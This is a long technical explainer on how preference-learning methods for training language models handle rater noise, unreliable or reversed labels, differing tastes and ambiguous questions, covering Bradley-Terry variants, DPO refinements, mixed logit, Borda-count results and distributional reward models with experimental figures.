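At a gap of 0.41, a rater with λ = 2 chooses A 69% of the time, one with λ = 0.5 chooses it 55% of the time, and one with λ = 0 chooses it 50% of the time. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for learning from preferences, uses this formula to simulate raters, from those who guess at random to those who never make mistakes.

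Training estimates the rewards and the factors together. The loss on a label becomes −log σ(λ_i × d), where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, so a rater's labels affect the scores in proportion to λ_i. For close pairs, the information in a label grows with λ_i², so one label from a rater with λ = 2 is as informative as four from raters with λ = 1. Training needs no answer key, because it compares each rater's choices with the ranking that all the labels jointly support, and lowers λ_i for a rater who often chooses answers with much lower scores. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove that the choice probabilities determine the rewards and the factors, up to a shift, a common scale and a common sign, if the comparisons link all the items and the raters are linked by pairs they have both judged.

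The method also works with language models as raters. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, had eight small open models compare 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles, and measured how well the resulting rankings correlated with human scores. Averaging the models' stated probabilities gave a correlation of 0.452. A single Bradley-Terry fit to all of them gave 0.494, and adding a noise scale for each model gave 0.505, so most of the improvement came from requiring one consistent ranking. The separate scales helped most on coherence, raising the correlation from 0.54 to 0.57, but slightly lowered it on factual consistency.

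The estimated scales did track inconsistency. Qian and colleagues counted how often each model preferred one summary to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Models with fewer such cycles received higher factors, with a correlation of 0.90. *AGORA* (2026) applies the same idea to ratings on a scale. It estimates how sharply each judge's scores respond to quality and, separately, the judge's leniency, so a severe judge's 3 can count for more than a lenient one's. Related methods by Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, and in *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025) estimate reliability and quality together for human raters, who may rush, guess or lack the relevant knowledge.

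Hosseini and colleagues let λ_i become negative, so that training reverses the labels of a rater who reliably picks the worse option. But changing the sign of every reward and every λ leaves all the probabilities the same, so the labels alone can't determine which sign is right. Their method chooses a sign by starting with zero rewards and equal trust in everyone, which makes the first training step roughly a majority vote. In simulations, it found the right sign in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one reversed rater, and the wrong sign in all 200 runs with one reliable rater and three reversed ones.

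They then trained simulated robots on labels from simulated raters. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, with one rater in four reversed, their method reached about 85% success, while a method that trusted all raters equally stayed near zero. In a walking task, guessers mainly slowed learning. With two reliable raters and three guessers, the robot did poorly after 500 to 1,000 comparisons but well after 3,000 to 5,000, as the noise averaged out. A reversed rater was more useful than a guesser at first, because a reversed label still carries information. Replacing one of the three guessers with a reversed rater raised the score at 500 comparisons from 263 to 533.

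### Lapses and flips

A noise scale makes errors rare when the gap is large enough. People also press the wrong button or stop paying attention, and they may do so however obvious the better answer is. The usual model for this adds a lapse rate e, the probability that the rater answers at random:

P(A over B) = e/2 + (1 − e) × σ(gap).

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this correction in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained agents from human comparisons. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically chose within three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues fixed e at 10% instead of estimating it, on the grounds that a rater's chance of error does not fall to zero even when the difference is extreme. The probability of choosing A therefore stays between 5% and 95%.

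The loss is still the negative log probability of the recorded choice, but surprising labels now have much less effect. The table gives the pull of an upset label on the gap, in units of the standard logistic curve.

| Gap | Ordinary logistic | Rater with λ = 0.5 | Lapse rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.11 |

A low λ weakens all of a rater's labels, including the unsurprising ones. A lapse rate mostly discounts labels that contradict a large gap, because a lapse is the most likely explanation for them. At very large gaps, it discounts them even more than the Cauchy link does.

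In a flip model, the rater forms a judgment but records the opposite with probability ε. The probability of choosing A becomes (1 − ε)σ(gap) + ε(1 − σ(gap)), which equals the lapse formula with e = 2ε. A 10% lapse rate and a 5% flip rate therefore give the same choice probabilities, because a random answer matches the intended one half the time.

Developers can estimate a flip rate for each rater instead of a noise scale, but there is little evidence for preferring either. In the robot experiments of Hosseini and colleagues, flip rates led to slower learning and a lower final score, but the simulated raters followed the noise-scale formula, which favours the noise-scale method. On the news summaries, the noise-scale method of Qian and colleagues did better than one with flip rates when it used the models' stated probabilities. When both methods used only the choices, their results were nearly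 the same, at 0.483 and 0.484.

Two common variants of DPO assume one flip rate, ε, for the whole dataset. If p is the probability the model gives to a recorded choice, ordinary DPO pulls the model toward that choice with strength 1 − p. cDPO subtracts ε from the pull, so the pull reaches zero once p equals 1 − ε. rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the pull of every label, so that on average the extra pull from correct labels cancels the effect of flipped ones. Luo and colleagues tested both variants on a small language model with 19,852 comparisons, after reversing some labels at random. They measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. With 30% of the labels reversed, DPO won 34.5% of the time, cDPO 29.9% and rDPO 40.0%, although both variants received the true flip rate.

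The chance of a flip may also depend on the answers. For example, raters may make more mistakes on long answers because they take more effort to judge. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) use logistic regression to estimate a flip probability ε for each comparison from the lengths of the answers, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the model's current rewards. This ε enters the loss through the flip formula, and training alternates between updating the regression and updating the language model. A comparison with ε = 0.5 has no effect on the language model, and one with a higher ε trains it to prefer the answer the rater rejected.

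When Xu and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in one dataset, their method still ranked 71% of unaltered test pairs correctly, against 52% for DPO. The difference in the quality of generated answers was smaller, with their method winning 70% of comparisons against the model before preference training and DPO winning 64%. The test suits their method because they generated the flips with the same kind of logistic model that it fits, but they made the task harder by giving the method only the lengths.

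### A reliability weight for each comparison

The most flexible refinement gives every comparison its own reliability weight w, between 0 and 1. In the version by Luo and colleagues, the probability of the recorded choice is

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p).

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of one half makes the label uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. Because each label has its own weight, the model could discount any label, so the loss penalizes weights below 1. Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between lowering the weights of labels that strongly contradict the trained model and retraining with the new weights. Labels that match the model's predictions, or contradict them only mildly, keep a weight of 1.

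The true gap d between two answers limits how well any such method can detect a flipped label. Suppose an analyst knows d, sees one label, and must say whether someone flipped it, with flips and correct reports equally likely beforehand. Luo and colleagues show that the best possible rule is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 40% at a gap of 0.41 and 5% at a gap of 3. Finding every flip among n comparisons requires gaps of around log n, or about 10 for 20,000 comparisons. At gaps that large, a rater with logistic noise would choose the worse answer about once in 20,000 judgments. With one label per pair, an analyst can therefore detect errors on obvious pairs but can't reliably detect them on close ones.

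In the language-model test, the weighted method won 55.1% of the time with 30% of the labels reversed, against 34.5% for ordinary DPO. But it reduced the weight of only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones, and at most half of the labels it flagged were reversed. It still won 52.8% of the time when no labels were reversed, so some of the improvement may come from errors already in the data, or from learning less from surprising labels.

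Other methods weight individual labels and also estimate each rater's reliability. *RE-PO* (2025) alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be correct and updating the language model and the raters' reliabilities. For example, suppose a rater reports the true preference 90% of the time, and the model gives the rater's label a probability of 5%. The chance that the label is correct is then 0.9 × 0.05 divided by (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or 32%. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues object that standard methods treat pairs with high disagreement like unanimous ones. They too use estimated reliability to guide training.

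### When raters share an error

Voting and reliability estimates rely on independent errors cancelling, but many of raters' errors are probably not independent. Suppose answer A is worse than B by 0.5 but longer, and every rater unconsciously adds 1 to the utility of the longer answer. Each rater then wrongly chooses A with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. A majority of 101 raters chooses A 99% of the time, and collecting more labels brings the reward closer to the wrong value.

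Partly shared errors also limit how much voting can reduce error. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 raters reduces the error only as much as averaging 9 independent ones, and no number of raters does better than 10 independent ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that poor working conditions could produce such correlations, because distressed raters in the same conditions may shift their judgments in the same direction. The argument is mathematical and its numbers are illustrative, so it shows that a shared bias can remain in the reward but does not estimate the size of that bias.

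Reliability estimates can make a shared error worse. A rater who ignores length will often contradict a group that rewards it, and so will look noisy. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without known answers, no method can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. They reply that their scales reflect a judge's internal consistency, so a consistent judge who disagrees with the others may still gain influence. This holds only within limits, because if a rater's choices are uncorrelated with the shared ranking, the best-fitting λ is zero, however consistent those choices are. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such a factor measures how sharply a judge follows the ranking the model has learned, not objective correctness.

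The same estimates can discard or reverse the votes of a minority that has made no error. Suppose the 60 raters who chose A and the 40 who chose B are two firm camps that oppose each other on every question. A model with non-negative factors gives the 40 a λ of zero, so their votes no longer count. If the factors can be negative, the model reverses their votes and counts all 100 in favour of A. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found this kind of mistake in common methods for filtering out careless annotators on subjective tasks, which often removed people who disagreed instead of people who gave junk answers. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators worked best. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, trace the problem to the assumption that there is a single notion of desirable behaviour,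 which reduces disagreement to the majority's view.

Defenders of the single-utility reading can answer the objection about shared errors with outside information. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes reward models' preference for long or agreeable answers partly to raters who lack the time or knowledge to check the facts. It changes the Bradley-Terry model to account for how well a rater's feedback should match their true preferences, given what they know and can judge. In a setting where raters were likely to err, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy. Researchers can also use questions with known answers to compare a rater with the truth instead of with other raters. Both remedies suit factual accuracy, where someone can check the answer, but they offer little help in deciding whether a rater who prefers a blunt reply to a warm one has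 made a mistake.

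## What follows if the noise is difference between raters?

If the noise is difference between raters, the 60 who chose A and the 40 who chose B would mostly answer the same way again, because they want different things. Each rater i has their own stable utilities, u_i(A) and u_i(B), and perhaps some noise as well. The pooled win rate is the average of the raters' own choice probabilities:

pooled P(A over B) = average over i of F(u_i(A) − u_i(B)).

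*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) both start from this formula, which applies F to each rater's gap and then averages the results. A standard reward model instead applies F to one gap shared by all raters. Even if that shared gap is the average of the raters' gaps, the result is generally different.

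### When every rater is firm

*RLHF and IIA* (2023) considers the extreme case where people of each type always choose the option they like best and pick at random only among ties. The fitted gap then reflects only the sizes of the groups, as with the two firm camps described earlier. If 99% of people prefer A, the gap is 4.6, which looks like a strong preference even if the 99% barely care and the other 1% care a great deal.

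Population shares also don't add up the way utility gaps do. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. The Bradley-Terry model adds the two utility gaps and predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. If each rater has a fixed ranking, the figure could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, depending on how far the two majorities overlap and how the other raters rank A against C.

Majorities can even form a cycle. Suppose a third of the raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Dong and colleagues use these win rates to show that no reward can fit all three comparisons. The reward gaps around the cycle must sum to zero, but each win rate requires a gap of log 2. By symmetry, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward, so it predicts an even split on every pair,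 although every rater has a definite ranking.

The problem remains when raters are noisy. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry raters is not always a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose half the raters put A above B by 3 and B above C by 3, while the other half are indifferent among all three. A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A single Bradley-Terry model with those two rates would predict that A beats C 88% of the time, but the true figure is 75%, because the first half were already nearly unanimous and the second half still choose at random.

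### Mixed logit: tastes with a distribution

Economists have a standard model for raters who differ and are also noisy. They call it mixed logit, "logit" being their name for the logistic choice model. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, trace it to two papers from 1980. For a pair of answers, the formula is

P(A over B) = ∫ σ(α · (x_A − x_B)) dG(α).

Here x_A and x_B list the features of the answers, such as length or warmth, and α lists how much a rater values each feature. The distribution G describes how these weights vary across the population. The model still includes Gumbel noise, which produces the curve σ. In the version for a series of choices, α can stay the same for all of a rater's choices while the Gumbel noise is drawn anew for each one, so the model represents differences between raters separately from inconsistency within one rater.

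G may consist of a few groups, each with its own weights, or it may be continuous. Greene's *Discrete Choice Modeling* calls the first a latent class model and reserves "mixed logit" for the second. Suppose G is continuous, and A is one unit warmer than B but otherwise alike. If the weight on warmth is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, half the raters like warmth and half dislike it. The pooled win rate is then 50%, even though raters choose the answer they personally prefer 84% of the time on average.

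McFadden and Train prove that mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of almost any random utility model as closely as one likes. The theorem requires continuous and bounded utilities, a limited number of options, and no chance of exact ties. The proof first approximates the true utility by a polynomial in the observed features, with random coefficients. It then adds a small amount of Gumbel noise, which makes the model a mixture of logistic models. The approximation gets closer as this added noise shrinks, so nearly all the randomness ends up in the coefficients.

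The theorem guarantees that a good approximation exists, but it doesn't specify which distribution G to use or how many terms the polynomial needs. McFadden and Train add that the data may not be enough to determine the parameters, although they cite simulations in which fairly simple mixtures captured complex patterns. Mixed logit is also general enough to approximate a population of identical raters with normal noise, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that tastes differ. McFadden and Train offer both interpretations of the model, as a description of differing tastes and as a flexible approximation.

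*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language model training. Ordinary DPO multiplies every utility gap by the same constant β, whereas MixDPO draws β from a distribution that it learns during training. Its loss for a recorded choice is −log of the average of σ(β × gap) over that distribution. On Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, this improved overall alignment performance by 11.2 points. On PRISM, whose raters come from varied backgrounds, it also raised the average preference margin across demographic groups. The preference margin measures how strongly the trained model favours the answers people chose.

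MixDPO covers only part of what mixed logit allows. β is always positive, so raters can differ in how sharply they distinguish two answers but not in which one they prefer. MixDPO can represent a population of keen and lukewarm supporters of A, but not one split between firm supporters of A and firm supporters of B.

The method shows one way a heavier-tailed link can arise. Imai and colleagues consider a gamma distribution for β with shape parameter k. Their formula implies that the probability of an upset label falls like 1/d^k at large gaps d, instead of exponentially. With k = 1, it falls as slowly as under the Cauchy link. Each rater's choices follow a logistic curve, but raters with a very low β choose almost at random even when the gap is large, which makes the tail of the pooled curve heavier.

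### How much a strong preference counts

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by 1 unit of utility and 30% prefer B by 5. The average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so B has the higher average utility. The link function determines whether B also wins more than half the votes.

| Link | A's supporters choose A | B's supporters choose A | Pooled win rate for A | Weight of a B supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
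| Probit, Φ(gap) | 84% | almost 0% | 59% | 1.5 |
| Cauchy, scale 1 | 75% | 6% | 54% | 1.7 |
| Logistic, σ(gap) | 73% | 0.7% | 51% | 2.1 |
| Linear, 1/2 + gap/10 | 60% | 0% | 42% | 5 |

The last column compares how far each group's choices lie from an even split. Under the logistic link, A supporters choose A 23 percentage points more often than chance and B supporters choose B 49 points more often, so each B supporter counts as much as 2.1 A supporters. There are 70 A supporters for every 30 B supporters, so B wins only if this ratio is above 2.33, which happens only under the linear link.

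The three curved links compress strong preferences because a probability can't exceed 1. A rater who already chooses B 99% of the time can't choose it much more often, even if their preference grows. If B's supporters preferred it by 50 instead of 5, the average gap would fall from −0.8 to −14.3, but A's logistic win rate would fall only from 51.4% to 51.2%. A minority can therefore be too small to win, however strong its preference. If A's supporters all have a gap of 1, and that gap gives a 75% win rate as in the earlier comparison of links, each B supporter can offset at most two of them, so B always loses when less than a third of raters support it.

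Much of the difference between the curved links in the table comes from their noise scales. When each link is scaled so that a gap of 1 gives a 75% win rate, A wins 53% of the time under the probit and the logistic and 54% under the Cauchy. A heavy tail doesn't help the minority here, because it makes B's supporters choose A more often by chance.

Changing the noise scale can reverse the result. Under the logistic link, A wins 62% of the time at a noise scale of 0.5, 51% at 1 and 46% at 2, and B leads above about 1.12. More noise shrinks each gap relative to the noise, and a smooth link is nearly straight close to zero, so the votes of noisier raters reveal more about how strongly they feel. But the vote also moves closer to an even split and takes more labels to measure. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three answers where doubling the noise scale reverses DPO's ranking of two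 of them. The noise doesn't change average utility, and in their example DPO favors the answer with the higher average when the raters are noisier.

A linear link avoids compression because averaging before applying the link gives the same result as averaging afterward. A win rate of 42% is 1/2 + (−0.8)/10. Halpern and colleagues explain that unless the link is linear, two populations can have the same win rates but different average utilities. But a linear link is hard to justify as a description of raters. It requires the difference in noise to be uniformly distributed, which can't happen if the noise on the two answers is independent and has the same distribution. The formula would also give a probability above 1 for any gap greater than 5.

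The example also assumes that one rater's 5 and another's 1 are in the same unit. Because choices reveal utility gaps only relative to the noise, this means assuming that all raters have the same noise scale. Without that assumption or some other measure of intensity, we can't conclude from the votes that B has the higher average utility.

Even with a common unit, it is debatable how much the strength of each rater's preferences should count. Shirali and colleagues prefer the average for two reasons. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums of raters' utilities keep the same order for every set of rewards consistent with the choice data, and unequal weights would need a special justification. But a few people with extreme preferences can dominate an average. A curved link limits their influence by compressing strong preferences, though a developer who chose the logistic for its convenience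 did not deliberately decide to limit that influence.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

With more than two answers, a pooled reward model also has to reconcile many win rates in one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse how it does this. They write utility as u(a, z), where a is the answer and z is the hidden context, meaning anything that affects the rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. Given z, the rater picks the answer with the higher utility. The pooled win rate is the average of these choices over z.

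The context can be the rater's identity, in which case the noise is difference between raters. It can also be the day of the week, the instructions the rater received, or a random error in perceiving each answer. If that error is normally distributed and independent for each answer, the set-up becomes the Thurstone model. The framework's results about pooled rewards therefore hold whichever of these readings of the noise term is right.

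Their main theorem is that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, the average rate at which an answer wins against the alternatives. Suppose there are unlimited labels, every pair appears equally often, and the model is free to give each answer any score. At the lowest loss, a tiny change in A's score r_A makes no difference, which requires

sum over C of σ(r_A − r_C) = sum over C of P(A over C).

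Both sums run over all the answers, counting A against itself as half a win. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A, and the right side is the number A actually gets. The predicted number rises with the score, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The argument holds for any win rates, although earlier writers mostly assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was correct. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO.

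Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example in which the Borda count departs from both average utility and majority opinion.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Bradley-Terry score, with C at 0 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

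A has by far the highest average utility and beats each of the others 60% of the time. The reward model still ranks B first, because B beats C 90% of the time and these extra wins outweigh its losses to A. Without C in the data, A would come first.

Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best falsely said that they preferred C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and C's would rise to 0.53, so A would have the highest count, 0.57. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence the reward model therefore have an incentive to misreport.

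The theorem also implies that, for firm raters, the score doesn't reflect the intensity of their preferences. The Borda count then equals the average of each rater's percentile ranking of the answer, so an answer's score depends on how many alternatives each rater places below it, not on how strongly the rater prefers it. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a chatbot for college applicants asks its users whether they want information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would slightly prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out, even though low-income students lose much more than everyone else gains. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

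Ranking by Borda count tends to favour compromises. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly favour long summaries, one third strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest average utility, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. Medium summaries win 67% of comparisons against either alternative if raters always choose the summary they prefer, but only 50.3% if raters have unit logistic noise. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as rewarding broad acceptability, and note the classic criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

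The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developers sampled. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They find similar effects in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treat the four possible replies as competing answers and compare them using utilities estimated for three political groups. The Borda count ranks the third reply first, while average utility ranks "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in the sampling changes the Borda winner. But the utilities were estimated with a choice model rather than measured directly, so the average utility also depends on an assumed link.

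Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual kinds of noise, the two rankings agree if the answers' deviations from their average utilities are independent and identically distributed. These conditions are close to Thurstone's Case V, and they fit random errors of perception better than lasting tastes. A rater who likes warm replies will tend to like all of them, so the deviations for those replies are correlated. Divisive answers also have a wider spread than uncontroversial ones, so the deviations are not identically distributed.

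The difference may be small in practice when tastes vary only moderately. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 98 people who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. It compares the feature weights from one pooled logistic fit with the average of each person's own weights. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction, levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994, so collecting more choices did not remove the pooled fit's slight error. The task had only two features, the amount and the delay, so it gives little indication of how large the error would be when people disagree about many features of an answer.

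Other researchers have worked out how much average utility the Borda ranking can lose. They have also worked out how to recover average utility, for instance from response times or from several comparisons per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies the second approach.

### Rewards that are distributions

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context, called distributional preference learning. Instead of a single score, the reward model gives each answer a distribution of utilities. In the simpler version, the distribution is normal, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and

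P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)).

This is Thurstone's Case III, with a neural network estimating the scale values and dispersions. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility levels, so it can represent two opposed groups as two peaks, where a normal distribution would show only a wide spread.

To measure hidden context across a dataset, they compute r², the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between the answers' mean utilities. An r² near 1 means that these differences explain almost all the variation, and a low r² suggests that hidden context also affects utility.

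They first tested the method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin flip makes the utility either twice the number or zero, so the average still equals the number. The scores from ordinary preference learning followed the Borda count, which is about 0.89 for an option just below 0.8 but only 0.50 for an option at 0.9. The distributional version correctly estimated a wide spread of utilities for the options above 0.8.

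The second test used Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, and a dataset in which people had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, with the criterion as the hidden context. At first, the reward models could predict the criterion from the question, because most of the harmful requests were in the harmlessness data. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite criterion. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The ten-level version showed the same pattern, with 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

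They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful one. The table shows how often each model, trained on the combined data, preferred the harmful reply, and how often it agreed with human judgments of helpfulness on ordinary questions.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed on helpfulness |
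|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring uses the 1st percentile of each distribution instead of its mean, which penalises answers that do well by one criterion and badly by the other. Both versions did worse than the standard model when scored by their means, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring, not from learning a distribution alone. With cautious scoring, the normal version made 38 harmful choices instead of 47, a difference that could be partly chance, but the ten-level version made only 25.

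The experiment shows that the method can detect a strong conflict between two criteria, which the researchers deliberately made hard to infer from the questions. It doesn't show that a wide distribution means people have different tastes. Each person may have applied the assigned criterion consistently, and inconsistent judgments of an answer would also widen its distribution.

The formula also draws the utilities of the two answers independently, as if a different rater had scored each one. Suppose two divisive answers are nearly identical, except that one has a typo. Every rater may prefer the clean copy, but the model predicts an almost even split because the two distributions are wide and independent. It can fit the votes only by overestimating the difference between the means or underestimating how divisive the answers are.

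Several later projects build on this work. *MiCRo* (2025) models the population as a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each with its own reward, and lets the mixture depend on the context. Within each group, the same reward applies to both answers, which avoids the problem with near-copies. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) extends reward models that predict a mean and a standard deviation, and tests them on four datasets that record disagreement between raters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) learns more flexible distributions. The learned distributions had several peaks more often for answers on which people disagreed more, and the human ratings themselves often formed clusters, which a normal distribution like Thurstone's would miss.

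*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the Borda count theorem to identify which preferences remain when raters' comparisons are pooled. It assumes that each person's utility is the sum of a personal part and a safety penalty that everyone shares. If everyone ranks two options the same way, the one they prefer wins at least as often against every alternative, so it has the higher Borda count and the pooled reward ranks the pair correctly. Pooling can therefore preserve a shared aversion to unsafe behaviour even when raters disagree about much else. This guarantee requires a reward model that can give each option any score. Halpern and colleagues report that when the reward is a linear function of fixed features, a pooled fit can rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater.

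## What follows if the question has no clear answer?

If the question has no clear answer, a near-even vote comes from the comparison itself. Rewording the request or changing one of the answers might make the vote more lopsided. Recruiting raters who are more careful or have more similar tastes would not, because they too would have no good reason to choose A over B.

### Three situations that look alike

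The two answers may be equally good. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The question is what Ninette de Valois did professionally, and both answers say that she was a ballet dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 scored both at 8.5, but the training version of the dataset records the first as preferred.

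In other cases, each answer is better in a different respect. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on their first novel, and one reply is frank about its flaws while the other encourages them to keep writing. A rater who values both honesty and kindness may see strong reasons for each reply and have no way to weigh them. Fixing a typo in the frank reply would hardly make the decision easier, whereas the same fix would break a tie between two equally good replies.

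A request may also have several valid readings. One user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One answer was an in-character introduction as a database, and the other was a command prompt awaiting input. The better answer depends on what the user wanted, which the raters can only guess. The size of the split between raters shows how common each guess is. If experienced programmers always expect the command prompt, the disagreement also reflects lasting differences between raters, so ambiguity and heterogeneity can overlap.

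A forced choice produces the same kind of record in all these cases, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

### What annotators disagree about

The PostgreSQL example comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied disagreement in two datasets of mostly real requests to chatbots. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing one answer or a tie and marking any preference as significant or slight. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

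A pair of answers counts as diverging here if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, which form four classes.

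| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Different valid readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
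| | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. To check the categories, three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with Cohen's kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences, not their mistakes. The low share of errors supports the claim about mistakes better than the claim about preferences. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers, and they had no repeated judgments to show whether an annotator who preferred the shorter answer would do so again. Only the first row of the table clearly describes ambiguity in the request. The researchers probably also undercounted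 equally good answers, because they left out the pairs on which nobody felt strongly.

### Whether reward models register the disagreement

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models can distinguish contested pairs from pairs on which annotators agree. For each dataset, they trained one Bradley-Terry model on the majority vote for each pair and another on every annotator's label, both starting from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

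If a model's scores reflected disagreement, contested pairs would have smaller gaps. The researchers measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. Guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy is how often the model gave the higher score to the answer an annotator chose.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
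|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority vote | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Normal distributions, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Normal distributions, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over the five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing. Two much larger reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, reached only 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

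Training on all the labels did not help, probably because the model learns what annotators usually prefer, such as fuller answers, and applies it even to pairs where annotators disagree about the extra length. The loss pushes the gap towards zero for a training pair with two votes each way, but the model has to predict the gap for a new pair from the text.

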